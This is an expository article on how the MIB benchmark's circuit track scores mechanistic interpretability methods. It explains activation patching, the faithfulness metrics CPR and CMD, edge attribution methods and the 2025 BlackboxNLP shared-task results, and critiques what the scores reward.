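# What leaderboards for interpretability methods reward and what they miss

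## What interpretability methods look for and how they came to be ranked

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research in which researchers examine and alter the internal parts of a trained neural network to try to explain how it produces its outputs. Most of this work concerns language models, which take in text and compute a score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment that might come next. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine those scores, but nobody can tell why the model prefers one continuation to another just by reading those numbers. Researchers have therefore devised many methods for locating the parts of a model responsible for a given behaviour. Since 2025, public leaderboards have ranked these methods on shared tasks, though it is hard to say what a higher rank is evidence of.

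### Components, circuits and causal variables

Most readers would complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model scored the indirect object above the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

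GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head carries information from one position in the text to another, while an MLP block transforms the information at each position separately. Heads, MLP blocks and single neurons are all components, meaning parts of the network in which a researcher can intervene. A component's activation is the set of numbers it outputs for a particular text. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, together with the connections (edges) between them, that someone proposes as the mechanism behind a behaviour.

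The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary and John sentence contains 26 attention heads, most of them in groups with a recognisable function. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information to make later heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. In effect, the algorithm lists the names, removes any that occurs twice, and outputs the one left over.

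A circuit is a claim about where a computation happens, while a causal variable is a quantity inside the computation. To add 27 and 15 by the schoolroom method, one adds 7 and 5, writes down 2, carries 1, and then adds 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4. The carried digit is a causal variable of that algorithm. A model that answers 42 may represent the carry internally, or it may get to 42 in some other way. Researchers look for the carry in the model's hidden vectors, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Because the carry may not correspond to any single number in a list, they use a featurizer, which maps the hidden vector to a new set of coordinates, and search for the variable there. To test a candidate, they take its value from a sum with no carry, such as 23 + 14, and insert it while the model is working on 27 + 15. The schoolroom algorithm with its carry forced to 0 gives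 32. If the model now also answers 32, that is some evidence that the researchers have found the carry.

### Activation patching on one sentence

The test on the carry is a form of activation patching, which means replacing a component's activation with another value, usually the one it takes on a different prompt. That prompt, called the counterfactual input, is a copy of the original altered in a chosen way. For the Mary and John sentence, it could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer becomes "John". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the following procedure.

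1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and record by how much the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John". In GPT-2 small the right name leads by 3.56 on average.
3. Run the original prompt again, but at one chosen component, say a head in the tenth layer, overwrite the activation with the saved one. Later layers compute as usual from whatever now reaches them.
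4. Compare the two leads. If Mary's has shrunk, or John has overtaken her, the component was carrying information that distinguishes the two sentences. If nothing has changed, the information took another route.
5. Repeat for every other component of interest.

Each test needs two prompts and three runs of the model, according to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts.

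Patching does not reveal what the two prompts have in common. Both are in English, mention a store, and call for a name. A head that registers "a name comes next" has much the same activation on both prompts, so patching it has little effect, however heavily the model relies on it. The choice of counterfactual therefore determines what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that replacing "Mary" with "Alice" shows where the model holds the names themselves, whereas changing all the names at once disturbs every part of the procedure. They recommend small changes for exploring a model and wide ones for confirming a circuit.

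The direction of the patch also matters. Inserting counterfactual activations into the original run shows which components are necessary for the model's answer, while inserting original activations into the counterfactual run shows which are sufficient to restore it. If the output requires both component A and component B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one repairs nothing. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no effect. Real models contain such redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name-mover heads of GPT-2 small, Mary's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally play this role took it over.

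To test a whole circuit, a researcher leaves its components intact and ablates the rest of the model by replacing its signals with counterfactual, average or zero values. If the model still outputs "Mary", the circuit is to some degree faithful. Faithfulness, in the broad sense, is how closely a circuit or an aligned variable reproduces the model's behaviour under intervention.

### Why results from different papers did not compare

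Before 2025, nearly every research group measured faithfulness differently. A typical paper introduced a method, tried it on one or two tasks in a small model, and reported a metric of its own. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that anyone who ablates a model has to make: how finely to divide the network; whether to intervene on components, edges or whole paths; what value to insert; at which positions in the text; whether to destroy the original signal or restore it; and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it. It tabulates seven well-known earlier works, no two of which made the same six choices. For example, Wang and colleagues evaluated their circuit by replacing heads with average activations at specific positions, while a study of how GPT-2 compares numbers patched along paths, at all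 positions, with activations from a corrupted prompt. Researchers also scored the results differently. Some compared the full probability distributions over next words, while others counted how often the right answer came near the top.

Miller and colleagues re-tested published circuits, including the one for indirect objects, and found that their faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in ablation. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's methodology as well as the circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit work, notes that switching the ablation method can reverse the ranking of two discovery methods, and that numbers from different papers are not comparable because each code repository has its own choice of ablation built in.

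Several benchmarks had already covered parts of the problem. *RAVEL* (2024) tested whether methods could isolate one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, without disturbing its other attributes, and compared five families of methods on the model Llama2-7B. *CausalGym* (2024) measured how well methods could change a model's behaviour on a set of linguistic tasks. SAEBench evaluated only sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. None of the three could have ranked a method for finding the indirect-object circuit.

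### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to provide a common standard for judging whether new methods "achieve real improvements". The paper's 23 authors include developers of several of the methods it compares. The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit localization track, competitors try to find the components and edges that matter most for a task. In the causal variable localization track, they try to find where a model's hidden vectors store a particular quantity, such as the carried digit.

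The two tracks share four tasks. The first two are indirect object identification and addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits. The third is a set of multiple-choice questions that contain their own answers (a box is brown; what colour is the box?), so the model has to handle the format but needs no outside knowledge. The fourth is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science questions in an easy and a hard version. Mueller and colleagues chose the first two because interpretability researchers had studied them extensively, and the last two because researchers had not studied them as much. The variable track also uses part of RAVEL, with prompts about the country, continent and language of cities.

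The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) note in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the benchmark concentrates on pairs of model and task where the model is right at least 75% of the time. There is little point in looking for the mechanism of an ability that a model lacks. The circuit track also has a fifth model, from a collection called InterpBench, which researchers trained to contain a known circuit. They can therefore check directly whether a method ranks the true edges above the rest, which isn't possible for the other four models because their true circuits are unknown.

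Every prompt in the benchmark comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, which removes one source of disagreement between papers. Competitors get training, validation and public test prompts. The organisers keep a private test set, which for the indirect-object task contains names and objects absent from the public training and test sets. Competitors can get a score on the private set only by uploading their results to the leaderboard. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), a competition built on MIB, allowed two submissions a week, which limited how much anyone could learn about the hidden prompts by trial and error.

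In the circuit track, a participant uploads either a single file of importance scores or nine circuits for each pair of model and task. The file is the simpler option. It scores every component or edge, and the organisers build circuits of nine sizes from the highest-scoring ones. If the participant uploads circuits instead, the smallest can keep at most 0.1% of the model's edges and the largest at most half. The organisers then measure how well the circuits perform the task and how closely they reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. In the variable track, a participant uploads a trained featurizer, its inverse, and a list of the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable, along with a script, if needed, that specifies the words at which to intervene.

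A submission to the circuit track identifies which heads are important, but the file format has no place to record what they do. Wang and colleagues would therefore earn no points for the seven classes of heads and the three-step algorithm that made their indirect-object circuit interesting. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) similarly criticizes MIB and related benchmarks for testing whether a method finds the right components while hardly examining how it explains them.

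MIB acknowledges that it makes a choice, and it describes a benchmark as a statement of what a field should care about. It also warns against hill-climbing on narrow tasks, which means adjusting a method until its score rises on a few fixed problems. Still, it is optimistic about its first results. The benchmark separated good methods from poor ones, which MIB treats as added reason to believe that the field has made real progress. Whether that inference holds depends on what the scores measure.

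### Three questions about a high score

We can ask three questions about a circuit that ranks first: whether it matches the model's behaviour under the benchmark's intervention, whether it is the mechanism the model uses when nobody is intervening, and whether it helps anyone learn something new about the model. MIB's scores bear directly on the first question. They bear directly on the second only in the InterpBench model, which its makers built for that purpose. In the original work on indirect objects, Wang and colleagues tested a single circuit in all three ways, and their results show that the answers can differ widely.

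The circuit matched the full model well. When every head outside the circuit was replaced by an average activation, the right name's lead was still 87% of its usual size.

The evidence about the mechanism was less reassuring. Wang and colleagues describe a model that runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which suffices. A researcher who finds only one can reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly and still miss half of what the model does. The team therefore proposed a stricter test, completeness, which disables the same components in the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still agree. The two agreed when components were picked at random or removed one functional class at a time. But a search designed to provoke disagreement found sets of heads whose removal made them differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. A cruder circuit, without the backup heads,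 matched the full model about as well as the careful one did, so a ranking based on matching alone would have rated the two circuits about equally. Random removals were enough to show that the cruder circuit was incomplete.

Another problem is that ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. A circuit may then score well because it happens to work with the replacement signals, not because the model ordinarily uses it.

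Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to learn something new about the model. They predicted that if the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. To test this, they put an extra sentence between the trip to the store and John's gift, for example one about Mary having a good day, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. This is the kind of result one would hope to get from interpretability, because knowledge of the model's internals led to the discovery of a failure in its behavior. But the sentences are simple, and Wang and colleagues granted that a patient person could have found them without the circuit.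 Showing that the circuit helped would require comparing people who had it with people who did not, and MIB includes no such comparison.

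## How the circuit track turns faithfulness and size into one number

MIB's circuit track plots each submission as a curve of faithfulness against circuit size and ranks methods by an area on that graph. The ranking depends heavily on how size and faithfulness are measured and how the area is calculated.

### The faithfulness ratio

The basic quantity is the lead, m: the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that the counterfactual input would make right, averaged over the test prompts. Arad and colleagues give the faithfulness f of a circuit C in a full model N as

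f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

m(N) is the lead in the untouched model. To get m(C), the organisers replace the signal on every edge outside the circuit with its counterfactual value and measure the lead again. For m(∅), they do this to every edge in the model, so none of the original computation remains.

Suppose Mary leads by 3.5 in the full model. Swapping every signal in effect gives the model the other sentence, and John leads by 3.5, so m(∅) is −3.5. A circuit that restores Mary's lead of 3.5 has f = 1, and one that leaves John 3.5 ahead has f = 0. If the two names tie, f is 0.5, so a circuit can be "half faithful" while favoring neither name. If Mary leads by 7, f is (7 + 3.5) / 7 = 1.5.

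A value above 1 means that the circuit's output favors the right answer more strongly than the full model's does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer. For example, the indirect-object circuit of Wang and colleagues includes two heads that lower the logit of the right name, and a circuit without them can score above 1.

One could instead count how often the right answer comes out ahead, which would give the score an upper limit. But a logit difference also registers partial effects too small to change the answer. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this advantage in *Matryoshka attribution*, where they also criticise the metric.

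### From a curve to two scores

The nine circuits in a submission may keep at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the model's edges. The full model, where f is 1 by definition, supplies a tenth point at 100%. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve through these ten points, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best. Both use the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. If p₁ to p₁₀ are the ten sizes as fractions of the whole and f₁ to f₁₀ the faithfulness at each, then

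CPR = Σ ½ (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ)(fᵢ + fᵢ₊₁), for i from 1 to 9

and CMD is the same sum with |1 − f| in place of f.

Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two metrics because people want circuits for different purposes. CPR suits someone looking for the parts of a model that make it good at a task, who doesn't need edges that hurt its performance. Someone who wants to explain the whole algorithm, including its mistakes, needs those edges too. CMD is meant for that purpose, so it penalizes a circuit that outperforms the model as much as one that underperforms it by the same amount.

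MIB's code ranks edges differently for the two metrics when building circuits, as Nikankin and colleagues (2025) point out in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. If edges that help the right answer have positive scores and edges that hurt it have negative ones, ranking by signed score leaves the harmful edges until last, as CPR requires. Ranking by absolute score adds the influential harmful edges early, as CMD requires.

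### Counting edges

Some methods rank edges, others rank whole components, and others still rank single numbers within a component's output. To put them all on one axis, MIB converts everything into edges. A circuit that includes a component includes every edge leading out of it, and if the circuit keeps only part of the component's output, those edges count in proportion:

|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|, summed over all edges (u, v) in the circuit

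N_u is the set of numbers in the output of component u, and N_C is the set of numbers that the circuit keeps. A head in GPT-2 small outputs 768 numbers, so if a circuit keeps 192 of them, each of the head's edges counts as a quarter of an edge. Dividing the total by the number of edges in the full model gives the percentage on the horizontal axis.

This means that including a whole head can use up much of a circuit's edge limit. Each head in GPT-2 small has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input receives an edge from every component in the earlier layers. Adding the edges into the MLP blocks and the final output gives 32,491 in all. A head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the total, which is more than any of the four smallest circuits can include. A head in the tenth layer has only 76, or 0.23%. A method that ranks edges can keep just the one connection through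 which a head matters for the task, which uses 0.003% of the edges.

This accounting is defensible because a circuit that includes all 409 connections is much less specific than one that includes a single connection. But it also means a component-level method can identify exactly the right heads and still have no circuit small enough for the low end of the curve.

### A worked example

The trapezoidal rule gives each of the ten circuits a fixed weight, equal to half the distance between its neighbours on the grid, or half the distance to its only neighbour if it is at either end. CPR is the sum of each circuit's f multiplied by its weight. The table gives the weights, along with the faithfulness of two invented methods.

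| Share of edges kept | Weight in the score | f, method A | f, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0075 | 1 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Method A finds a circuit with 1% of the edges that reproduces the model's lead exactly. Method B's circuits recover none of the lead until they include a tenth of the edges, and then they exceed it. Most people who wanted to understand the model would choose A, but B wins on CPR, with 1.26 to A's 0.99. A wins on CMD, where lower is better, with 0.01 to B's 0.41.

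B has the higher CPR because f has no upper limit. It loses 0.07 relative to A by failing at 1, 2 and 5%, but gains 0.34 because f exceeds 1 for its larger circuits. If f never rose above 1, no method could score more than 0.999, so any CPR above that means f exceeded 1 somewhere on the curve. Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced, leads the official leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Such averages also give more weight to pairs of model and task where the full model only narrowly prefers the right answer, because the denominator of f is small there and a given gain in logits raises f more.

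Large circuits get most of the weight in the score. The grid is roughly logarithmic, with as many circuits between 0.1 and 1% of the edges as between 10 and 100%, but the area is linear in size. The range from 0.1 to 1% therefore takes up less than 1% of the graph's width, while the range from 50 to 100% takes up half. Shrinking A's perfect circuit from 1% of the edges to 0.1% would be a considerable scientific achievement, but it would raise A's CPR by only 0.0065. Raising f from 1 to 1.1 in the circuit with half the edges would add 0.04, about six times as much.

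Linear weighting also gives points to methods that have found nothing. A random ranking breaks the computation almost everywhere, so f stays near 0 up to 50% of the edges and then has to reach 1 at 100%. The entire CPR comes from the triangle under this last segment, which has an area of 0.25, so a CPR of 0.3 is only slightly better than random. The remaining area below the line at 1 gives a CMD of 0.75. Arora and colleagues mention the unearned 0.25 in a footnote, and the random baseline that Arad and colleagues report has a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 on the benchmark's four main models.

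CMD penalises overshoot, but it shares CPR's linear weighting, and *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this weighting produces the same odd result on both metrics. On a grammar task in the model Qwen3-1.7B, the paper compares a ranking that recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward with one that recovers nothing until about 1% of the components are included and then overshoots. The late ranking scored better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and slightly better on CMD (0.05 against 0.06, where lower is better).

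Their alternative, the circuit recognition score, caps f at 1 and averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1 to 0.2% counts about as much as the range from 10 to 20%. The early ranking scores higher on it, 0.76 to 0.59, and in the invented example A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.39. Because of the cap, a circuit that doubles the model's lead scores the same as one that matches it, so someone who cares about exact agreement would still need CMD.

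### Minimality as a test on each component

Wang and colleagues assessed minimality differently, by checking whether each head in their circuit contributed enough to justify including it, rather than by size alone. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that this check, like the completeness check, involves searching through possible circuits.

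Let F(C) be the performance of circuit C on the task, and let C∖K be the circuit with the set of components K removed. For each component v of the circuit, there has to be some set K for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large, meaning that removing v makes a clear difference once K is gone. K is needed because components can be redundant. If three heads all copy "Mary" to the output, removing any one of them may change little, but removing the third after the other two should change a lot. If removing a head never makes a difference, whatever else is missing, the researcher should drop it from the circuit.

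MIB has no counterpart to this test. It accounts for minimality only through the horizontal axis, so an unneeded edge lowers a method's score only if it takes the place of a useful one. The larger circuits, which are weighted heavily, have plenty of room for unneeded edges. The circuit with half the edges of GPT-2 small holds about 16,000. However, MIB's approach scales better. Searching over sets of components is feasible for 26 heads in a small model, but hardly for every submission to a leaderboard with eleven model-task pairs.

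### How methods rank the edges

Exact patching ranks edges directly by patching each one in turn and recording how far the lead falls. For GPT-2 small and a hundred prompts, this takes more than three million runs. On Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Vaidyanathan and colleagues needed up to 97 minutes per task to patch just the 1,024 attention heads, and a model has far more edges than heads.

Exact patching measures the exact effect of only one change at a time, so a ranking made from single swaps can put the most important heads too low even when every measurement is correct. In GPT-2 small, backup heads compensate for the name movers. Because of this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 for the main name movers and 0.74 for the backups, which ranks them in the wrong order. When they held downstream components at their original values to prevent this compensation, the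 effects became 1.16 and 0.60.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of swapping each edge instead of measuring it in a separate run. It multiplies δ, the difference between the sender's output on the original and counterfactual prompts, by the gradient, which is the slope of the lead with respect to the receiver's input. Scoring all the edges takes only one run on each prompt and one backward pass.

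The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from the original signal to the counterfactual one. If the lead stays flat for the first half of the way and drops by 2 over the second half, exact patching gives an effect of 2, but EAP gives 0 because the slope at the starting point is 0. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from non-linear responses in the rest of the network, not from the patched component itself. They compared the estimates with exact patching on fourteen pairs of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7 to 69% of the spread of true effects. One head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 small ranked seventh by exact patching but twenty-seventh by the estimate, so a circuit built from the estimate's top twenty heads would leave it out.

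Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). It averages the slope at several points along the way. In the example above, four evenly spaced points have slopes of 0, 0, 4 and 4, measured per full journey, and their average is the correct 2. The method has two variants. EAP-IG-inputs blends the two prompts' word embeddings (the vectors that represent their words) in several proportions and runs the model on each blend. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations inside the model instead. Both take several times as much compute as plain EAP, but they remain practical because they estimate many edges together. Zhang and Wang calculate that integrating separately for each head of an 8-billion-parameter model, with ten steps, would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

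Mask learning chooses a circuit by training. Each component or edge gets an adjustable number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its own signal is mixed with the counterfactual one. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together, typically to keep task performance high while a penalty pushes as many as possible towards 0. Because the numbers change together, the method can detect when two edges are redundant or work only as a pair. Arora and colleagues list its usual drawbacks: training can be unstable, the penalty needs careful tuning, and each new circuit size requires training another mask, whereas a single ranking yields circuits of every size.

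### The 2025 baselines

Arad and colleagues compare the results of MIB's standard methods with those of the new competitors. The table shows some of these results, with CPR before the slash and CMD after it. "Mean" and "counterfactual" are the replacement values each method used when searching for its circuit, and a dash marks a score they do not report.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Gemma-2 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | ARC easy, Llama-3.1 |
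|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | – / 0.75 | – / 0.69 | – / 0.75 | – / 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching, counterfactual | 2.30 / – | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| EAP, mean | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.68 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.07 | 0.34 / 0.28 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 1.20 / 0.03 | 1.29 / 0.06 | 0.55 / 0.01 | 0.80 / 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, counterfactual | 1.85 / 0.03 | 3.20 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.00 | 1.04 / 0.11 |
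| EAP-IG-activations, counterfactual | 1.82 / 0.03 | 2.07 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.71 / 0.30 |
| Attribution patching on whole components, counterfactual | 0.28 / – | 0.30 / – | 0.27 / – | 0.26 / – |

Integrated gradients did best overall. EAP-IG-inputs had or tied for the highest CPR of these baselines on seven of the eleven pairs of model and task. It beat exact edge patching on two of the three pairs for which both have scores, by 1.63 to 1.21 on indirect objects in Qwen-2.5 and by 1.16 to 0.85 on multiple-choice questions in the same model. Although it only approximates edge patching, it can score higher because the evaluation swaps thousands of edges at once, and the exact effect of swapping each edge alone only roughly predicts the effect of swapping them together.

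Plain EAP did much better when it searched with counterfactual values than with mean values. Its CMD was lower on all eleven pairs and its CPR higher on nine. But the evaluation also inserts counterfactual values, so a method that searches with them estimates the effect of the same intervention the organisers use to test it. A search with mean values estimates the effect of a different intervention. So does a search with "optimal" values, constants chosen to do the least harm, and it too had a worse CMD than the counterfactual search on the three pairs where Arad and colleagues report it. The comparison is good evidence about how to score well on MIB, but it would take a second evaluation, with a different ablation, to show that the circuits found with counterfactual values are better in any wider sense.

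Whole-component attribution patching had a CPR between 0.26 and 0.30 on seven of the eleven pairs, about what a random ranking would get. Having to include whole heads explains why small circuits fail, but small circuits hardly affect the score. A CPR of 0.26 implies that even the circuit with half of all the edges recovered almost nothing. A few badly ranked components could be enough to cause this. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the first MLP block alone eliminates performance on every task they tried. Arora and colleagues also compared their own ranking with those of the weaker gradient methods, and found much more disagreement about MLP blocks than about attention heads. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, whole-component patching scored 1.69, well above the 1.05 of EAP-IG-inputs.

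Later work has improved on these baselines. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports results for RelP, which can replace integrated gradients and changes how gradients pass backwards through a model's non-linear parts. On the five Llama-3.1 tasks, RelP had the best CMD on three and the second best on the other two.

A method's CPR and CMD describe different circuits, because MIB's code builds one set of circuits for CPR and another for CMD from the same importance scores. For any single curve, CMD must be at least as large as the gap between CPR and 1, apart from rounding, because the area between the curve and the line can't be smaller than the difference between the areas under them. On indirect objects in Gemma-2, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20, so the circuits behind that score must have a CMD of at least 2.2. The table correctly gives 0.04, because it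 reports the CMD of the other set. The circuits with the high CPR are therefore a poor match for the model's behaviour, but a reader who sees the two scores side by side could easily assume that EAP-IG-inputs had found circuits that were good in both respects.

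## The 2025 shared task and what competitors changed to raise their circuit scores

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task was the first open competition on MIB's circuit track. Three teams entered eight methods. They had to submit results for only three pairs of model and task: indirect objects in GPT-2 small, indirect objects in Qwen-2.5, and multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. One team combined the scores of existing methods, another kept the existing scores but changed how it used them to choose edges, and the third scored whole paths through the model.

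### Combining the scores of several methods

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, suspected that each method is biased towards different components, so an average might be more reliable than any single score. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores that EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations give to each edge. The scores need no rescaling because all three methods estimate the same quantity. The plain mean worked better than the maximum, which favours edges that any one method ranks highly, or the minimum, which favours edges that all three rank highly.

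The sequential ensemble uses a fast method's results as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower mask-learning method.

1. Take the absolute value of each edge's EAP-IG-inputs score and rank the edges within each layer.
2. Convert the ranks into starting probabilities of keeping each edge, so that they average a chosen level (10% for GPT-2).
3. Train the mask for 1,000 steps.
4. Restore the signs. A mask value indicates how much an edge matters but not whether it helps or hurts the right answer, and CPR depends on that distinction. The team either reused the signs from EAP-IG-inputs or took them from the gradient of a performance measure with respect to the mask.

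The hybrid ensemble is the plain average of all four scores: the three attribution scores and the trained mask.

The team ran an automated search on the validation set to choose the learning rates, the target sparsity and the way of restoring signs. The search minimized CMD − CPR, so it tuned the method directly for the leaderboard's own metrics. Raising CPR could improve this value much more than lowering CMD could, because CPR has no upper limit and CMD was already within a few hundredths of its minimum on most of these tasks.

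### Choosing edges more carefully

Nikankin and colleagues noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score can change sign depending on which prompts are used to compute it. Across ten samples of prompts, 9.1% of edges had both positive and negative scores for GPT-2 on indirect object identification, and 6.5% did for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. The team tried three remedies.

Bootstrapping means sampling new training sets with replacement from the original one and recomputing every score on each. The team drew τ = 10 sets and kept an edge only if the interval μ ± 1.96σ/√τ did not contain a fixed threshold, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's ten scores. This filter is more lenient than a standard 95% interval because the spread across bootstrap samples already estimates the uncertainty in the score, and dividing it by √10 makes it about three times smaller. If the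 threshold is zero, an edge can pass even though its score has the opposite sign from its mean in roughly a quarter of the samples.

The second remedy, the positive-edge ratio, targets CMD, where MIB's ranking by absolute score can let in too many harmful edges. The team reserved a share of the circuit's places for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute score. With 100 places and a ratio of 0.6, the 60 edges with the highest positive scores go in first, followed by the 40 remaining edges with the largest absolute scores.

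Finally, the team replaced the usual greedy algorithm, which starts at the output and works backwards, adding the best edges that feed components already in the circuit. It never reconsiders a choice. Integer programming searches for the best whole set instead. If a(e) is the score of edge e, and xₑ is 1 when the circuit includes the edge and 0 when it does not, the solver has to

maximise Σ a(e)·xₑ, subject to Σ xₑ ≤ k

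where k is the edge limit. Further constraints ensure that every component between the input and the output has at least one edge coming in and one going out. The solver reached much higher total scores than the greedy algorithm, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues infer that attribution scores are some way from the true importance of the edges. The sum may be partly to blame as well, because it ignores redundancy between edges, and a better solver can't fix that.

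On the validation sets, the bootstrap filter raised CPR on all six model-task pairs the team tried, but it worsened CMD on four of them, from 0.03 to 0.28 on the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5. The team therefore combined integer programming with the filter for CPR and with the positive-edge ratio for CMD, tuning the ratio separately for every pair. On the public test sets, each method beat the greedy algorithm on four of the six pairs, and the improvements in CMD were all smaller than 0.003.

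### Scoring whole paths

When a researcher patches the edge from one component to another, the second component's changed output reaches everything after it, so the edge's score includes effects that travel by many routes. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (isolating path effects), measure one route at a time. For a path that runs from a through b and c to the output, they compute

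Δa = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a)
Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)
Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

Here f is the function that a component computes, x is its original input, and x′_a is the counterfactual input to a. Each component on the path receives only the change from the one before it, and everything else stays as it was. Adding Δc to the signal just before the output shows how much this path alone affects the answer.

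A model has too many paths to test them all, so the search starts at the output and extends a path backwards only while its measured contribution stays above a threshold. This assumes that a longer path never contributes more than the part already tested. MIB's format doesn't accept paths, so the team gave each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths that contain it. This discards the information about which edges work together, the most distinctive part of the method's output.

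Brunello and colleagues also compared their method's results, outside MIB, with the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand in GPT-2 small. The method recovered 97.5% of that circuit's components and 47.6% of its edges. These percentages don't account for anything the method included wrongly, so a circuit consisting of the entire model would get 100% on both.

### Scores on the private test set

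The table shows CPR before the slash and CMD after it for each of the three required pairs. The baseline is the private-test score that Mondorf and colleagues report for EAP-IG-inputs.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
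| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Edge selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Path scoring, counterfactual | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

The hybrid ensemble has or ties for the highest CPR on all three pairs, but its average CMD is 0.03, the same as the baseline's. Its gain on GPT-2 was mostly overshoot. The parallel ensemble beat the baseline on both indirect-object tasks but lost about a third of its CPR on multiple choice.

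Arad and colleagues give the GPT-2 baseline as 1.85 instead of 1.89. According to Mondorf and colleagues, 1.85 is the score on the public test set. The difference hardly affects the hybrid ensemble, but it matters for the edge-selection entry. Edge selection improves on the organisers' baseline CPR for EAP-IG-inputs on seven of the nine pairs it covers, but it does not improve on the private-test baseline for any of the three required pairs. The score of 2.30 for exact edge patching on GPT-2 may also come from the public test set. If so, the hybrid ensemble's comparable score is 2.23, which makes it slightly worse than exact edge patching, although it appears to be better.

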